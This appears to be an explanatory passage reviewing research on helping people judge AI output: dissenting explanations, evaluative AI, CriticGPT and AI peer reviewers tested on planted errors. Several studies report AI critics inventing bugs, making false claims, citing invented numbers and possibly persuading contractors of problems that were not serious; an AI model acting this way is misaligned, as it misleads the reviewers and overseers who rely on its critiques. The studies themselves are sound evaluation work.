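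Reingold and colleagues found more support for their main hypothesis. People who saw the dissent followed 49% of the wrong labels, compared with 61% of those who saw one explanation (p = 0.001) and 60% of those who saw mixed evidence from one model (p = 0.009). Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw the dissent (57.6%) and those who saw one explanation (59.3%, p = 0.21). They conclude that dissenting explanations reduce overreliance without reducing accuracy.

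But if people followed fewer wrong labels and were no more accurate, they must also have followed fewer correct ones. We can calculate how many from the published averages.

| | One explanation | With dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on the 8 reviews the model got wrong | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Correct decisions on the 12 reviews the model got right | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Correct decisions in total | 11.9 | 11.5 |
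| Wrong labels followed | 61% | 49% |
| Right labels followed | 73% | 62% |
| d′ | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The dissent prevented about one mistake per person on the 8 reviews and caused slightly more than one on the 12. The value of d′ did not change, so by this measure people became more cautious but no more discerning.

Another 45 people judged the reviews with no help and were right 61% of the time. The group that saw the dissent differed significantly from them on only one of the 20 reviews, so the second explanation seems to have mostly canceled the influence of the first. The linear model was right on only 60% of these reviews, so people had little to gain by following it.

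The experiment also could not show whether a dissent helps people find errors, because the researchers chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so everyone in the third group saw a dissent every time. In ordinary use, the presence of a dissent would be informative, as disagreement among bleeding detectors was. In the first row of the training table, the linear model was wrong in 15 of the 28 disagreements (54%) but in only 23 of the 292 agreements (8%).

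In the experiment, showing people the dissent lowered the share of wrong labels they followed by 11.5 percentage points and the share of right labels they followed by 10.5. At those rates, showing it improves decisions only if the first model is wrong in more than about 48% of disagreements. The linear model was wrong just over that often when it disagreed with the ordinary network in the first row, but in only about 26% of its disagreements with the network trained with a penalty of 0.5.

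It is also unclear whether the arguments themselves mattered, because no group saw the second model's label without its highlighted words. The contrary label alone might have had the same effect. A few participants reported following whichever version had more highlighting, which is a poor way to weigh evidence.

### Objections for people who trust too much

A language model can write objections without a second classifier. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), GPT-4o wrote one or two reasons an AI's answer might be wrong, and participants saw these reasons while answering questions or making diagnoses. After each question, they rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

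Some participants saw objections only when their last trust rating was above 8. Among the high-trust cases where they initially disagreed with the AI, overreliance fell by 10–23% and accuracy rose by 8–20%, depending on the task. Showing objections every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, constant objections led high-trust participants to worse decisions than no objections did.

Each condition had only 20 or 30 participants. A forced ten-second pause with no objection also improved decisions when trust was high, so some of the benefit may come from interrupting people rather than from the content of the objections.

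### Evidence without a recommendation

Even when an objection is raised, the decision still centers on the model's answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues for removing that answer. He imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. When Miller described them to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

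Miller calls the second approach "evaluative AI". The system makes no recommendation, and the user chooses which options to examine. He intends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes that people have time to consider, so it would not suit an emergency nurse who gets forty alerts a day.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on the weight of evidence:

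weight = ln [P(feature | option) / P(feature | any other option)]

Suppose 60% of expensive houses have top-quality construction, compared with 15% of other houses. Top-quality construction then has a weight of ln(60/15) = 1.39 in favor of "expensive". A negative weight would count against "expensive".

The researchers asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of them. Participants gave a probability for each price range, and the researchers graded these with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. In the table, "matched" means a participant gave the model's answer, whether or not they could see it.

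| Display | Brier score | Matched wrong predictions | Matched right predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 82% |
| Evidence for the model's choice, with the choice hidden | 0.30 | 54% | 59% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 76% |

Showing evidence about every price reduced agreement with wrong predictions much more than agreement with right ones. d′ was 0.61, compared with 0.28 when people saw a recommendation, which is a more encouraging result than the one for hotel reviews. However, the comparison favored hiding the recommendation, because a recommendation that is wrong half the time does a lot of harm. These rates imply that the method would help only when the model was wrong about more than a quarter of the houses, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction found the right price.

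Hiding the recommendation also does not remove the model's errors, because the evidence comes from the same model. For one expensive house, all the evidence favored "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant in a follow-up group who saw this evidence chose "medium".

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit with a more accurate model. In this experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. One group had to click to see the evidence for and against, as Miller proposed. Its average Brier score was 0.230, the worst of the five groups and close to the 0.250 from always guessing 50%. People without help scored 0.200, and those who saw only a recommendation scored 0.173. The differences were not statistically significant.

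Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened all the evidence. The task also had just two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and there was less to learn from examining both. The model was right about 15 of the 20 individuals from whom Kornowicz drew the cases, so its recommendation was useful.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), by Yin, Miller and colleagues, still counted only a handful of attempts to build evaluative AI systems. It proposes representing the evidence as a network of weighted arguments that support or attack one another. In its simplified medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. A doctor who thought the system had given too much weight to a cough could lower that weight and see whether the ranking changed. Yin and colleagues did not test the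 proposal on users. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

### CriticGPT

For long outputs, such as computer programs, a useful objection has to identify the faulty part. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found many more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code written by ChatGPT.

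To create training examples, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had found it. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

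It also invented bugs, and together with trivial complaints these were much more common in its critiques than in human ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but not escape it. Their program generated 28 critiques of each answer and selected the one with the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of comments

With a larger bonus, the selected critiques were longer, found more real bugs and made more false claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that reviewers preferred these joint critiques to those of an unassisted person more than 60% of the time.

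These tests used only code with known bugs, so they do not show how often CriticGPT would object to correct code. In a closer test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the criticism, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without criticisms, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic therefore either found real problems or persuaded contractors that it had. In the other 76% of cases, its objection did not reveal a serious problem.

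### Errors found and errors invented

A test needs flawed and unflawed versions of the same work to measure both kinds of mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Language models inserted 357 errors, from a wrong sign in a minor term to a citation that reversed another paper's conclusion. Twelve AI reviewers then read the altered papers and clean copies.

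The table gives the share of inserted errors that four of the systems found in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which retrieves cited papers and checks calculations with software. Claude Code is a programming agent that can run its own checks. The other two are single language models. All four worked from the same detailed instructions or a close version.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
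|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% |

On machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors and Skepthical 77%. The choice of model mattered most, and tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked, such as the text of a cited paper. Two small models trained on thousands of human reviews or on finding errors in papers found fewer than 3% of the errors in either field.

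On the clean copies, most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and objections to the mathematics were the main source of false alarms. This rate excludes objections the researchers considered vague or debatable. Language models and programs, rather than experts, decided which objections were valid. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical ones, which may have favored Skepthical.

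*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 planted errors in 10 papers. It argues that researchers can now measure how many errors a reviewer finds, but that measuring how many of the reviewer's objections are valid would require experts to check each one. Planted errors may also differ from the errors scientists make.

An objection that matches no known error may still be correct. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 paper criticisms that an automatic count would have marked false because they matched nothing on a list of known limitations. Researchers judged 40 correct but more specific than the list, and 27 plausibly valid. Another 20 repeated limitations that the criticized paper had already stated, and only 13 were wrong, some because they cited invented numbers.

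Some invented objections are easy to check. *PremiseCheck* (2026) gives the example of a review that criticizes a paper for leaving out a comparison that the paper reports. A reader can check this by looking for the comparison, and PremiseCheck automates the step by testing a review's factual claims against the paper. An objection that depends on judgment, such as a complaint that a proof is not general enough, takes more expertise to dismiss.

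Using a different model as the critic may help only a little. *ACT as Human* (2025) compared ways to choose which machine-made image labels a person should check. On a set of about 50,000 small photographs, 2,805 correct labels were sent for checking when GPT-4o criticized its own labels, compared with 2,692 for the best critic from another model and 4,866 for random selection.

An answer may be wrong even if the model checking it finds no errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using language models for research in economic theory, reports that the checking model raised false objections about notation and demanded needless generality, but it treats missed errors as the greater concern. If the model that writes a proof and the model that checks it both accept the same false lemma, repeated checks will not catch the error.
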